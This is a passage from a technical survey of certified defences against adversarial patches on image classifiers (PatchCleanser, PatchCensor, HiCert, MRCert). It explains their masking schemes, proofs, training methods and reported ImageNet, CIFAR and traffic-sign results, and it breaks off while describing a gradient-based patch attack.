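The figures in both papers still give the attacker more freedom than a single patch allows, because the reported worst case uses one location to cause the most missed objects and possibly another to cause the most false reports. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that no attacker may be able to achieve this. When they limited the attacker to one location per image, chosen to cause the most missed objects, certified average precision on MS-COCO was 46.0 instead of 44.9. Choosing the location to cause the most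 false reports gave 49.5. The true worst case for a single location therefore lies between 44.9 and 46.0, so requiring a single location could add at most about one point.

A larger overestimate may come from the contents of the patch. At a location where both the dog and the bicycle are vulnerable, the certificate assumes that one patch can hide both. But the two attacks may need different pixels, as with MajorCert's classifiers. PatchDEMUX records only where each class fails, so it cannot rule out a single patch that hides both.

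Some of the remaining failures are real weaknesses. Many objects in MS-COCO are small, and when a patch covers a whole object, the classifier has only the surroundings to use. But 36 masks can cover every patch location only if each mask is larger than the patch, so a mask may hide an object that no patch of the permitted size could cover. The certificate for that class can then fail even though the classifier would still recognise the object despite a real patch.

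## PatchCleanser: testing every pair of masks

The 36 masks that Jacob and colleagues use for multi-label images come from PatchCleanser, a defence that Xiang and colleagues published in 2021 for single-label classifiers. Unlike the voting defences, PatchCleanser hides only one or two regions of the image. Most of the image stays visible, so a defender can use any classifier, including large ones that would do poorly on narrow strips.

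A mask overwrites the pixels in a rectangle with a fixed value. If the rectangle contains the whole patch, the masked copy is identical to the one the same mask makes from the clean image. The defender does not know where the patch is, so the defence tries masks all over the image. At least one of the copies is then free of the patch, but it is hard to tell which.

### Masks that cover every patch location

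Take a row of n pixels, a patch p pixels wide, and masks m pixels wide that start every s pixels. Wherever the patch starts, some mask starts at the same pixel or at most s − 1 pixels to its left. That mask contains the whole patch if m is at least p + s − 1. For a budget of k masks, Xiang and colleagues therefore choose

s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up,

m = p + s − 1.

The patch can take n − p + 1 positions, and each mask covers the whole patch at s of them. The last mask ends at the edge of the row, even if it starts fewer than s pixels after the previous mask. For a photograph, the formulas apply separately to the width and the height.

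A 39×39 patch covers 3% of a 224×224 image and has 186 possible positions along each side. With six masks per side, the stride s is 31 pixels and the mask width m is 69 pixels, which gives 36 masks. Each mask fully covers the patch at 31² = 961 of the 34,596 possible locations, and no location is fully covered by two masks.

### Two rounds of masking

The defended classifier first classifies 36 copies of the input, each with one mask. If all the copies get the same label, as usually happens with a clean image, it returns that label.

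If the labels differ, the classifier tests each mask whose copy did not get the most common label. It leaves that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classifies the results. If all of these copies get the same label as the copy with the single mask, the classifier returns that label. If no mask passes this test, the classifier returns the most common label from the first round.

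The second round works because a first mask that covers the patch leaves only clean pixels visible, and hiding a few more of them should not change the label. If the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will cover it, and the label will probably change.

### The certificate and its proof

To certify a clean image with correct label y, a program runs the network on every copy of the image with one or two masks applied. The image is certified if the network labels every copy y. With 36 masks, there are 36 one-mask copies and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 two-mask copies, so the program runs the network 666 times. None of these copies contains a patch, since the tests have to start from the clean image. Zhou and colleagues argue in MRCert that no fixed number of masks can certify an input that already carries a patch.

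For the proof, suppose that the certificate passes on x, and let x' be the same image with a patch. At least one mask contains this patch. Call it A. Since A hides every pixel that the attacker changed, x and x' look the same under A, with or without a second mask. This has three consequences for the masked copies of x':

1. In the first round, the copy with mask A gets y.
2. Whichever mask a second round starts from, the copy that adds A gets y.
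3. If a second round starts from A itself, every copy gets y.

No patch can make the classifier return a label other than y. If the first round is unanimous, the shared label must be y, because the copy with A gets y. If a second round ends in agreement, the shared label must again be y, because one of its copies includes A. If the most common label in the first round is wrong, the copy with A disagrees with it, so the classifier runs a second round from A. Every copy in that round gets y, so the classifier returns y before it reaches the fallback.

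The proof uses only the copies that include the mask over the patch, so an image that fails certification can still be provably robust at many patch locations. If the only misclassified copy is the one with masks A and B, the proof still holds for a patch under any of the other 34 masks. With the 39×39 patch, that is 32,674 of the 34,596 locations. A successful attack would have to place the patch at one of the remaining 1,922.

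The same 666 tests certify a faster classifier that Xiang and colleagues call challenger masking. When two masks give different labels, it classifies the image with both masks applied and discards the mask whose label doesn't match the result. If the image is certified, a mask that covers the patch is never discarded. The number of network runs grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square, but clean accuracy is slightly lower.

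### What one misclassified pair gives an attacker

Suppose every copy of the image with one or two masks gets the label y, except the copy with masks A and B, which gets a wrong label c. The certificate then fails because of that one copy. To exploit this, an attacker has to place the patch where only A or only B covers it, and then has two ways to get a wrong answer.

One way for the attack to succeed is through the second round. If mask A covers the patch, the patch is still visible in the copy with only mask B. The attacker needs this copy to get the label c, along with the 34 copies that combine B with a mask other than A. The copy with both A and B gets c anyway. The patch must therefore produce the same wrong label in 35 copies, each with different parts of the image hidden.

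The other way uses the fallback and does not need this agreement. With the patch under A, the copy with mask A gets y, but its second round includes the misclassified pair, so the classifier discards A. If the patch gives the other 35 one-mask copies the same wrong label, which need not be c, the classifier falls back on that label. A majority of 19 of the 36 copies can be enough, but the attacker must then also disturb the second round of every mask whose copy still gets y.

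Misclassifying the image under even one pair of masks can therefore be a serious weakness, because a patch that fools the undefended network will often still fool it when one mask covers another part of the image. CrossCert's extra warnings mark the answers that come from the fallback. Zhou and colleagues also run a second round from every mask, so that a certified image never reaches the fallback.

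Some images that fail certification are still robust. Suppose that masks A and B together hide a dog, but no 39×39 patch can mislead the network while most of the dog is visible. The image fails certification because of this pair. Yet for every patched version of the image, the network labels all 36 one-mask copies "dog", so the classifier returns "dog" in the first round.

The masks next to A can also protect an image. They start 31 pixels to either side of A and overlap it, so each hides part of a patch under A. If the patch sits in the middle of A's range, each neighboring mask leaves a strip 16 pixels wide visible, out of the patch's 39. Moving the patch to one side narrows one of the strips. The classifier finds a stable second round with a neighboring mask and returns y unless the pixels each mask leaves visible can change the prediction on at least one copy that includes that mask.

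The certificate ignores all of this and in effect lets the attacker choose the label of every copy in which even one patch pixel is visible. It is exact against such an attacker for these mask sets, because each mask is the only one that covers some patch location. If a single mask A gives a wrong label, the attacker puts the patch where only A covers it and gives every other copy the same wrong label. If a pair of masks gives a wrong label, the attacker uses the fallback. So, as with the vote rules, testing more combinations of masks would not make the certificate tighter. The certificate is loose because it gives the attacker control of copies that show part of the patch but whose labels no real patch could change.

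### Fewer masks have to be larger

The number of masks also matters, because a mask must be wider than the patch unless there is one for every position. Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with a row of six pixels and a patch two pixels wide:

| Number of masks | Width | Starting pixels | Copies to test | Most pixels hidden by a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 15 | 4 of 6 |
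| 3 | 3 | 0, 2, 3 | 6 | 6 of 6 |

Suppose a network recognises the object from any two clean pixels. With five masks, every pair leaves at least two pixels visible, so the certificate passes. With three masks, the pair that starts at pixels 0 and 3 hides the whole row. The network then has no visible pixels to classify, so the certificate normally fails, even though the patch itself hides only two pixels.

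Using three masks instead of five can make the classifier itself less robust, as well as the bound less tight, because the masks are part of the defended classifier. If the patch covers the first two pixels, only the mask at pixel 0 covers it, and the other two masks leave it fully visible. If both of those masked copies get the same wrong label, that label is the most common one. The empty row then makes the second-round predictions for the mask at pixel 0 disagree, so the classifier returns the wrong label. With five masks, the same network would have been safe from this patch.

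For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 photograph, the formulas give these sizes:

| Masks per side | Number of masks | Side of each mask | Copies to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 128 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 96 | 45 |
| 6 | 36 | 64 | 666 |
| 193 | 37,249 | 32 | about 694 million |

Even with 36 masks, each mask hides four times the area of the patch. Xiang and colleagues varied the number of masks for a Vision Transformer on 5,000 ImageNet images. Certified accuracy rose from 44.3% with four masks to 62.2% with 36, and most of the gain came from the first increases in the number of masks. Classifying an image took 79 milliseconds with four masks and 672 milliseconds with 36, compared with about 17 milliseconds for the undefended network.

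*CertMask* uses many more masks but only one round. Against patches covering 2% of a photograph, its masks are 48×48 pixels, and six of them cover each patch location. This takes 1,176 masked copies by its own formula. It reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet, compared with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. But its theorems concern how often the masks cover the patch, and its rule for choosing a label looks open to attack. When the copies disagree, the classifier returns a label that occurs exactly six times, if there is one, and otherwise the most common label. Suppose the six copies that hide the patch get the correct label. An attacker could leave one more copy with that label, so that it occurs seven times, and turn all the rest to a single wrong label, which the classifier would then return. Without a proof that rules this out, it is doubtful that 75.5% is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

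### Results in 2021

With a Vision Transformer and 36 masks, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the image. The best earlier defence in Xiang and colleagues' comparison, a version of PatchGuard, had 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy.

Much of this improvement comes from the network. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet was higher than the clean accuracy of any of the earlier defences. Its own clean accuracy is less than one percentage point below that of the undefended Vision Transformer, whereas defences that rely on small image regions start from much weaker classifiers.

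Certified accuracy falls gradually as patches get larger, and it was still 20.5% against 112×112 patches, which cover a quarter of the image. For patches of this size, the mask formulas give masks of 130×130 pixels, and two of them in opposite corners hide about 65% of the image. The network has to recognise each certified image from the remaining third.

The defender can also choose masks for patches that aren't square. Such patches caused problems for defences based on strips. Xiang and colleagues found six rectangles, from 5×224 to 224×5 pixels, such that every rectangular patch covering at most 1% of the image's pixels fits inside at least one of them. With masks for all six, certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% against square patches alone.

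For two separate patches, PatchCleanser replaces each first-round mask with a pair of masks, so certification requires testing combinations of up to four masks. With 36 masks to choose from, this means 66,711 masked copies of each image. Certified accuracy against two square patches, each covering 1% of the image, was 45.8% on the same number of images.

### Training networks to see past the masks

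The certificate passes only if the network recognises the object behind any two masks, and ordinary training does little to ensure this. Xiang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their networks with Cutout, a method that hides random parts of the training images, in this case two 128×128 squares. They reported these certified accuracies, where SVHN is a collection of photographed house-number digits:

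| Dataset and patch area | Network | Ordinary training | Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% | Vision Transformer | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | Vision Transformer | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | ResNet | 39.4% | 78.8% |
| SVHN, 2.4% | ResNet | 0.9% | 65.3% |

On SVHN, clean accuracy rose only from 96.6% to 96.9%. Two networks with nearly the same clean accuracy can therefore differ by more than 60 points in certified accuracy.

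Random squares often miss the part of the image that matters. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead trained on the pairs of masks that cause the highest classification loss. Finding the worst pair exactly takes 666 network runs per training image. Their method, Greedy Cutout, takes 71 runs because it finds the worst single mask first, keeps it in place, and then searches only for the worst second mask. A faster version takes 26 runs. For each of the two masks, it tries nine large masks, picks the worst, and then tries only the four smaller masks that together cover it.

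With a Vision Transformer on ImageNet and patches covering 3%, the faster version raised certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.0%. With a ResNet, certified accuracy rose from 50.9% to 56.6%. Training on random pairs from the defence's own masks gave 50.3%, no better than ordinary Cutout, so the gain came from choosing difficult pairs. On CIFAR-10, the faster version was nearly as accurate as training on the exact worst pairs, with a ResNet reaching 84.3% compared with 85.1%.

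The size of the gain is less certain on SVHN, where Saha and colleagues report a rise from 55.5% to 67.5% with a ResNet. The 55.5% comes from their own run of Cutout training, for which Xiang and colleagues had reported 65.3%. Differences in fine-tuning, or chance, apparently matter almost as much here as the choice of masks.

Training cannot help when two masks hide the whole object, as Saha and colleagues found for some images. Xiang and colleagues saw lower certified accuracy for small objects.

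### Traffic signs

Traffic signs are a hard case because a small symbol in the middle often determines the class. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tests PatchCleanser on 2,000 images of German traffic signs from GTSRB, using a small convolutional network that takes 32×32 images and a pretrained ResNet-50 that takes 128×128 images. The patches cover 2.4% of the image. In the 32×32 images, each patch is 5×5 pixels and each of the 36 masks is 9×9.

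With ordinary training, a single mask at the border caused an error rate of about 3% in the small network. Each of the four masks over the centre raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%. With the digits covered, signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same, and the certificate failed on all 651 speed-limit images.

The remedy was to train on pairs of the defence's own masks. One mask of each pair could be anywhere, and half the time the other came from the 16 masks nearest the centre. Every training image carried masks. The attack ran 100 optimisation steps on each test image, with the patch at one random location:

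| Network | Training | Clean accuracy with defence | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under patches with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small convolutional | Masked | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Masked | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The 1.7% to 4.8% baseline exaggerates the advantage over PatchCleanser as Xiang and colleagues normally use it, because the baseline networks were trained without masked images. Plain Cutout had already produced a similar improvement on house numbers. Random pairs did no better than Cutout in Saha and colleagues' tests, so any further gain may come from the emphasis on the centre, but the traffic-sign paper does not compare its training with Cutout.

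Certified accuracy rose by 52 and 55 points, while accuracy under patches rose by only 8 and 11. One explanation is that many of the newly certified images were already robust. In the small network with ordinary training, 71% of the test images survived the attack but had no certificate. If that attack were strong, the failure to certify these images would be almost no evidence that they are vulnerable.

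But the attack was weak and was not aimed at the defence. Even without any defence, the small network classified 76.1% of the patched images correctly. An attacker targeting the defence would put the patch under one of the masks that fail, which on these signs means over the symbol. The misclassified copies would then keep the classifier from settling on the correct label. Such an attack could probably break many of the 71%, but the experiment cannot show how many.

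Some of the failures are real. On images without a patch, the defence lowers the small network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.8%, because when a mask covers the symbol, the second-round predictions can all agree on the wrong label. Under the attack, the network with ordinary training did worse with the defence than without it.

A failed certificate was a somewhat better sign that an image was vulnerable after the masked training. Under the attack, the small network misclassified about 28% of its uncertified images with ordinary training and about 41% with masked training. For ResNet-50, the share rose from 27% to 36%. The masked training had apparently removed many certification failures that this attack could not exploit.

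Masked training did not make the certificate tighter, because it changed only the network and not the masks, tests or proof. For the small network, true robust accuracy was between 1.7% and 72.8% with ordinary training and between 53.5% and 80.9% with masked training. These ranges overlap, so they do not prove that robustness improved, although it probably did, since accuracy under patches also rose.

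## Certifying images whose masked copies disagree

PatchCleanser needs copies with two masks because it has to return the correct label despite a patch. Certified detection requires only a warning when a patch causes a wrong answer, so copies with a single mask are enough.

### One-mask agreement

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) applies this idea to Vision Transformers. The network classifies the whole image and a set of masked copies. The masks are arranged so that every possible patch fits inside at least one. The system returns the label of the whole image and warns if any masked copy gets a different label. A clean image is certified if every masked copy gets the correct label y.

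To prove this, suppose that x passes and that x' is a patched version of x which the network labels c instead of y. Some mask A covers the patch, so the copies of x and x' under A are identical, and the network labels both y. It labels the whole patched image c, so the system warns because the labels differ.

PatchCensor uses a Vision Transformer, which divides the image into square tiles and passes information between them. It hides a tile by excluding it from this exchange. If tiles are P pixels wide, the number of tiles that a patch w pixels wide touches in each direction is at most w/P, rounded up, plus one. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a 30×30 image has nine 10×10 tiles. A 5×5 patch can sit on the corner where four tiles meet, so each mask hides 2×2 tiles, and four mask positions cover every case. For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 photograph with 16×16 tiles, the same formula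 gives masks of 3×3 tiles and 144 positions.

In the 2023 version of their paper, Huang and colleagues report 81.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet. For patches covering 2% of the image, their results table gives a certified accuracy of 69.4%, and their abstract gives 67.1%. The clean accuracy equals that of the undefended network because the masks never change the returned label, but it includes correctly classified images that trigger a warning without any patch. When a correctly classified clean image fails the certificate, at least one of its masked copies must disagree with the correct label, so the system warns. By the table's figures, this happens on 12.4% of all images.

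Using most of the image helps especially when objects are small. Huang and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images and padded them back to their original size. At 20×20 pixels, PatchCensor certified 66.6% of the images, compared with 10.8% for PatchGuard and 1.0% for derandomized smoothing. At full size, the figures were 88.9%, 53.2% and 51.9%. PatchGuard and derandomized smoothing have the harder task, since they must return the correct label.

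The certificate fails if even one masked copy gets a different label from the others. Suppose the copy with mask A gets a wrong label c. An attacker can put the patch under A and try to make the whole image and all the other copies get c too. Mask A hides the patch, so the copy with A still gets c. If the attacker succeeds, all the predictions agree and the system raises no alert. As with PatchCleanser, the certificate assumes that the attacker controls the prediction for every copy that shows any part of the patch.

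### Using the confidence of the dissenting copies

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies some images whose masked copies disagree. Its method, HiCert, also uses the network's confidence, which is the probability the network assigns to the label it returns. When a mask hides an important part of an object, the network often returns the wrong label, but with low confidence. If the same mask covers the attacker's patch, the confidence is exactly as low, and the attacker cannot raise it.

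HiCert has a threshold τ between 0 and 1. It warns if either of these conditions holds:

- a masked copy gets a different label from the whole image;
- a masked copy gets the same label as the whole image, but with confidence below τ.

A clean image with correct label y passes the certificate if every copy with a wrong label has confidence below τ. The certificate puts no condition on the copies labelled y.

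To prove the guarantee, take a clean image x that passes, and a patched version x' that gets a wrong label c. Let A be a mask that covers the patch. The copy with A has the same label and the same confidence for x and x', which leaves three cases:

1. The copy with A gets y. This differs from c, so HiCert warns.
2. The copy with A gets a wrong label other than c. This also differs from c, so HiCert warns.
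3. The copy with A gets c. Since c is wrong and x passed the certificate, the confidence is below τ, so HiCert warns.

In an example with three masks and τ = 0.8, the correct label is "cat" and each patch fits under only one mask.

| Input | Whole image | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C | One-mask agreement | HiCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | cat | cat, 0.95 | cat, 0.90 | dog, 0.60 | Warning | Warning |
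| Same image, patch under C | dog | dog, 0.99 | dog, 0.99 | dog, 0.60 | Silent | Warning |
| Same image, patch under A | dog | cat, 0.95 | dog, 0.99 | dog, 0.99 | Warning | Warning |
| Another clean image | cat | cat, 0.97 | cat, 0.92 | cat, 0.70 | Silent | Warning |

The first image fails the one-mask certificate because of copy C, and the patch in the second row shows how an attacker can exploit this. HiCert certifies the image because copy C has a confidence of only 0.60. If that confidence were 0.85, the certificate would fail and the same attack would go undetected. The last row shows a drawback of HiCert, which is that it can give a warning even when all three copies are correct. One-mask agreement certifies this image without a warning, but HiCert gives one because the confidence of copy C is below 0.8.

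HiCert changes the rule for warnings, and therefore which images can be attacked successfully, rather than proving more about the same system. Under one-mask agreement, the first image in the table is vulnerable if the attacker can produce the second row. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues could attack almost all such images. HiCert's certificate still assumes that the attacker fully controls these copies, including their confidence, and under this assumption it is exact for the same mask sets as PatchCleanser's certificate.

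### Certified accuracy and warnings

For each image that HiCert adds to certified accuracy, the network classifies the whole image correctly but mislabels at least one masked copy. This disagreement makes the system warn even without a patch. HiCert guarantees that no patch on these images can cause a wrong answer without a warning.

Zhou and colleagues measured both sides of this on ImageNet with 32×32 patches and 36 masks. They used a Vision Transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, whose clean accuracy was 82.5%. They also tested PatchGuard++, a 2021 detection method that uses confidence in the opposite way. It warns only if the prediction on a masked copy disagrees with confidence above τ, and certifies an image only if the predictions on all masked copies are correct with confidence above τ.

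| Rule | Certified accuracy | Certified and silent when clean | Warnings on correctly classified clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 61.4% | 5.6% |
| One-mask agreement | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.6 | 80.0% | 57.0% | 30.9% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.7 | 81.2% | 51.5% | 37.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% |
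| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 83.4% |

The first two columns give shares of all images, and the last gives a share of only the correctly classified ones. As τ rises, certified accuracy approaches clean accuracy, but the system answers fewer images without a warning. Zhou and colleagues stress that HiCert reduces the gap between the two accuracies to 0.1 points, but this requires τ = 0.9, at which five out of six correctly classified clean images trigger a warning. At τ = 1, HiCert would certify every image by warning about every input.

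HiCert's extra warnings can be worth having where false alarms do little harm, because they also flag images that the network misclassifies without any attack. One-mask agreement gives no warning on 37.9% of these images, compared with 6.1% for HiCert at τ = 0.8. Among clean images that get no warning, 97.5% are classified correctly under HiCert, compared with 91.3% under one-mask agreement.

HiCert can certify images that the network misclassifies, since its certificate depends only on the labels and confidences of the masked copies. At τ = 0.8, it certifies about two thirds of the misclassified ImageNet images. One-mask agreement is almost useless for such images. In a separate test of 8,751 misclassified images, Zhou and colleagues found only one whose masked copies all got the correct label. PatchCensor can certify a misclassified image if all the copies repeat the same mistake, but this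 guarantees only that the system will detect a change in the label, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who wants to keep the wrong label.

On CIFAR-100, with patches covering 2.4% of the image, HiCert raises certified accuracy from 75.0% to 81.2% at τ = 0.5 and to 88.4% at τ = 0.8. On the traffic signs of GTSRB, with patches covering 2%, HiCert raises it from 74.3% to 80.7% and 91.7% at the same two values of τ. The gain also depends on the network. On traffic signs with 16×16 patches and τ = 0.8, certified accuracy rises from 42.8% to 80.6% for a ResNet and from 82.2% to 93.0% for the pretrained Vision Transformer.

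HiCert's advantage grows with patch size, because larger patches need larger masks, which make more copies disagree. When the patch on an ImageNet image grows from 16×16 to 112×112 pixels, HiCert at τ = 0.8 keeps more than 90% of its original certified accuracy, while one-mask agreement keeps 65.6%, which leaves it at about 47%. The network classifies 82.5% of the images correctly, so at least 43% of those have a copy that disagrees, and HiCert issues a warning for every one of them.

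Changing the shape or number of patches has a similar effect. In a test on 5,000 ImageNet images, Zhou and colleagues kept the total patch area at 1%:

| Patch | Certified accuracy | Warnings on correctly classified clean images |
|---|---|---|
| One square | 82.0% | 47.1% |
| One rectangle of any shape | 81.1% | 55.6% |
| Two squares | 80.2% | 61.2% |

Certified accuracy is hardly lower for two patches than for one. The added difficulty mainly affects the warning rate, so a comparison of detection methods needs both measures.

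### Images that HiCert cannot certify

HiCert fails when the network mislabels a masked copy with high confidence. Zhou and colleagues show a combination lock whose dial lies under one of the masks. Without the dial, the lock looks like an ordinary padlock, and the network labels it as one with a confidence of 0.95. In another photograph, of a flagpole beside a church, a mask hides the flag and the network predicts "church" with a confidence of 0.96. In both cases, the label fits what remains visible, so better training would probably not lower the confidence much.

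The certificate can still be too strict on these images, because a mask is larger than the patch and may hide the whole dial even if no patch could. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the pixels under the mask but outside the patch. This is difficult because the defender does not know which pixels under a mask belong to the patch.

CrossCert, described earlier, can certify some images whose masked copies disagree by comparing PatchCleanser with a voting classifier. For some images, it also guarantees both a correct answer and no warning, which HiCert does not. But it must run two defences, and its certified accuracy for detection is lower than HiCert's. Zhou and colleagues list CrossCert at 64.8% on ImageNet and 73.2% on CIFAR-100.

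### When the input may already carry a patch

All these certificates start from a clean image, but a deployed system cannot be certain that its input is clean. Even when a detector raises no alert, the input could be a patched version of an image that would have failed the certificate.

Huang and colleagues therefore describe their guarantee as statistical. When every copy agrees, the answer can be wrong only if the copy that hides the patch is wrong too. They estimate that this happens on at most about 31% of ImageNet images, the share of clean images without certified accuracy, provided that the images in use resemble the test images. This is an average over images. An attacker who can choose which images to patch would pick the ones with a dissenting copy, and we can infer little about those from the average.

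A proof for a single input has to start from the input itself. Write x̂ for the input, x for the unknown clean image and g for the defended classifier. Assume that x̂ is either x or a version of x with one patch of at most the stated size. Replacing the patch's pixels with the original ones turns x̂ back into x, so x belongs to B(x̂), the set of images within one patch of the input. If g returns the same label for every image in B(x̂), it follows that

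g(x̂) = g(x).

The system's answer is then guaranteed to be the one it would have given without the patch. Zhou and colleagues credit this argument to Yatsura and colleagues, who used it in a 2023 conference paper on systems that label every pixel of an image. But if the classifier gets the clean image wrong, a patched version can receive a certificate for the same wrong answer.

The check on x̂ is strict because the defender does not know where the patch is. If x̂ has a patch in one corner, B(x̂) also contains images that keep that patch and have a new one elsewhere. These images have two patches relative to x and no attacker made them, but the check must treat each as a possible clean original. A weaker check would require an assumption about what clean images look like.

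One can also start from a clean test image and ask whether every patched version of it would pass the check. This requires the classifier to keep its label on the two-patch neighbourhood

B²(x) = the union of B(x') over all x' in B(x).

Zhou and colleagues call an image that meets this requirement round-trip certified. The requirement is much stricter than robustness to one patch, so many images fail it even though no single patch could change the answer.

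The earlier ImageNet example with 224 strips shows how much stricter it is. With one 32×32 patch, the correct label must lead by more than 50 among the 174 votes the patch cannot reach. Two such patches can reach 100 votes, so the correct label must lead by more than 100 among the remaining 124. Two 48×48 patches can reach 132 votes, leaving only 92, so no image can pass even if every strip votes correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested a classifier with such strips and likewise certified no image against two patches of that size or larger.

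PatchCleanser's check has a more basic problem with patched inputs. Without the correct label, the defender has to compare all the masked copies with the label of the unmasked input. If the clean image passes and a patch then changes the network's label, the copy that hides the patch still gets the original label, which no longer matches the input's label. The check therefore fails on every patched version that fools the network, even though PatchCleanser returns the correct label.

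### MRCert

MRCert, which Zhou and colleagues presented in 2026, gets around this by treating clean and patched inputs differently. Its classifier applies four rules in order:

1. If every copy with one or two masks gets the same label as the unmasked input, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for a mask whose copy keeps its label when one or two further masks are added in any position, and return that label.
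3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose copy keeps its label under any one or two further masks, and return that label.
4. If there is no such pair, return the label of the unmasked input.

Clean images usually stop at rule 1. Rule 2 is meant for inputs with one patch and rule 3 for inputs with two. An input receives a certificate if it meets either of these conditions:

- Clean-input condition: every copy with up to three masks gets the same label as the unmasked input.
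- Patched-input condition: there is a mask M whose copy keeps its label y under any one, two or three further masks.

Each condition proves that the answer stays the same for every image in B(x̂). For the patched-input condition, take any image in B(x̂) and let A be a mask that covers its difference from x̂. On this image, every copy with M, A and up to two further masks gets y, because A hides the difference. The classifier must then return y, whichever rule it uses:

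- Under rule 1, all the tested copies agree with the unmasked label. One of them has the masks M and A, so the label is y.
- Under rule 2, the classifier settles on some mask N. Its tests include the copy with N, M and A, which gets y.
- Under rule 3, the classifier settles on some pair of masks. Its tests include the copy that adds M and A to this pair, which also gets y.
- The classifier never reaches rule 4, because the pair M and A satisfies rule 3.

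Rule 2 adds up to two masks, rather than one as in PatchCleanser's second round, because N may cover neither of two patches. Hiding both then takes two more masks. With only one more, a patch would always remain visible and could produce a stable wrong label.

The clean-input condition has a shorter proof. Every copy with A and up to two further masks gets y, so if rule 1 does not apply, A satisfies rule 2. Any other mask that satisfies rule 2 must also give y, because its tests include adding A.

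A clean image is round-trip certified if every copy with up to four masks gets the image's original label. Any patched version then meets the patched-input condition, where M is the mask that covers the patch. PatchCleanser uses the same test for two patches. A patched input can also meet the condition when the clean image is not certified, because the condition requires only one suitable mask M.

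### Results for clean and patched inputs

Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with PatchCURE, a 2024 defence that makes PatchCleanser's approach faster by masking the network's internal features. Both used the same trained network. The comparison also included the voting classifier from CrossCert, which uses strips 19 pixels wide. On clean ImageNet images, the results were as follows:

| Patch | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
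|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | Strip votes | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16×16 | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | Not possible |
| 16×16 | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32×32 | Strip votes | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32×32 | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Not possible |
| 32×32 | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert's additional guarantee lowers its certified accuracy on clean images, because the certificate requires agreement under three masks instead of two. For 32×32 patches, its certified accuracy is almost 14 points lower than PatchCURE's. Requiring the label to hold under four masks lowers it by another 24 points.

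To test inputs that really carried a patch, Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 random images and kept the worst patched version of each. They report what they call adversarial certified accuracy, which considers only the patched images that fool the undefended network. It is

(the number of these images for which the defence returns the correct label and the certificate passes) / (the number of these images).

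For 16×16 patches on ImageNet, MRCert's adversarial certified accuracy is 35.1%. The undefended network still classifies 14.6% of the 500 patched images correctly, so the 35.1% covers only the other 427, about 150 of which receive a correct, certified answer. Across all 500 images, the share is 44.2%. PatchCURE labels 67.6% of the patched images correctly, compared with 62.4% for MRCert, but its adversarial certified accuracy is zero, for the same reason that PatchCleanser's check fails.

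The set of images used for this metric depends on the strength of the attack, so figures for different patch sizes are not comparable. On CIFAR-10, MRCert's adversarial certified accuracy rises from 41.5% for 16×16 patches to 46.6% for 32×32 patches, but the share of all patched images with correct and certified answers falls from 77.4% to 46.8%. The smaller patches fooled the network on only about a third of the images, probably the hardest ones, while the larger patches fooled it on almost all of them.

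The patches targeted only the network, not MRCert's rules, so the 35.1% is also not guaranteed against other attacks. The guaranteed figure is the round-trip certified accuracy of 38.7%, which counts all images, including those the attack could not break. The corresponding result under the attack is 44.2%, but a patch designed to make the certificate fail would probably bring it closer to 38.7%.

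Different training might raise all of these figures without changing the proof. The network was trained only on images with one or two masks, but the certificates require it to recognise objects behind three or four. Zhou and colleagues also expect that fine-tuning designed for MRCert could help.

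## How large the gap is when certified classifiers are attacked

To measure the gap, researchers attack the defended classifier and compare the images that survive with the images that the certificate covers.

Suppose that a defended classifier gets 850 of 1,000 test images right without an attack, the certificate passes on 600 of them, and 780 survive an attack. Then 180 images are undecided and true robust accuracy lies between 60% and 78%. The 18 points in between have two parts:

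attacked − certified = (true − certified) + (attacked − true).

Undecided images that are robust add to the gap because the certificate is loose, and those that aren't add to it because the attack is weak. If 150 of the 180 undecided images are robust, the certificate accounts for 15 of the 18 points. If only 30 are robust, it accounts for 3 of the same 18 points.

The attack needs to run only on the 250 images that the classifier gets right but cannot certify. Attacking the other 600 is useful only for finding bugs in the code.

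### Why attacks miss vulnerable images

Most patch attacks start from random pixel values p inside the patch and improve them in small steps. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient g, which tells how the classifier's error would change with each pixel, and sets

new p = clip(p + α · sign(g)),

where α is the step size and clip moves any value outside the range 0 to 1 back to the nearest end.

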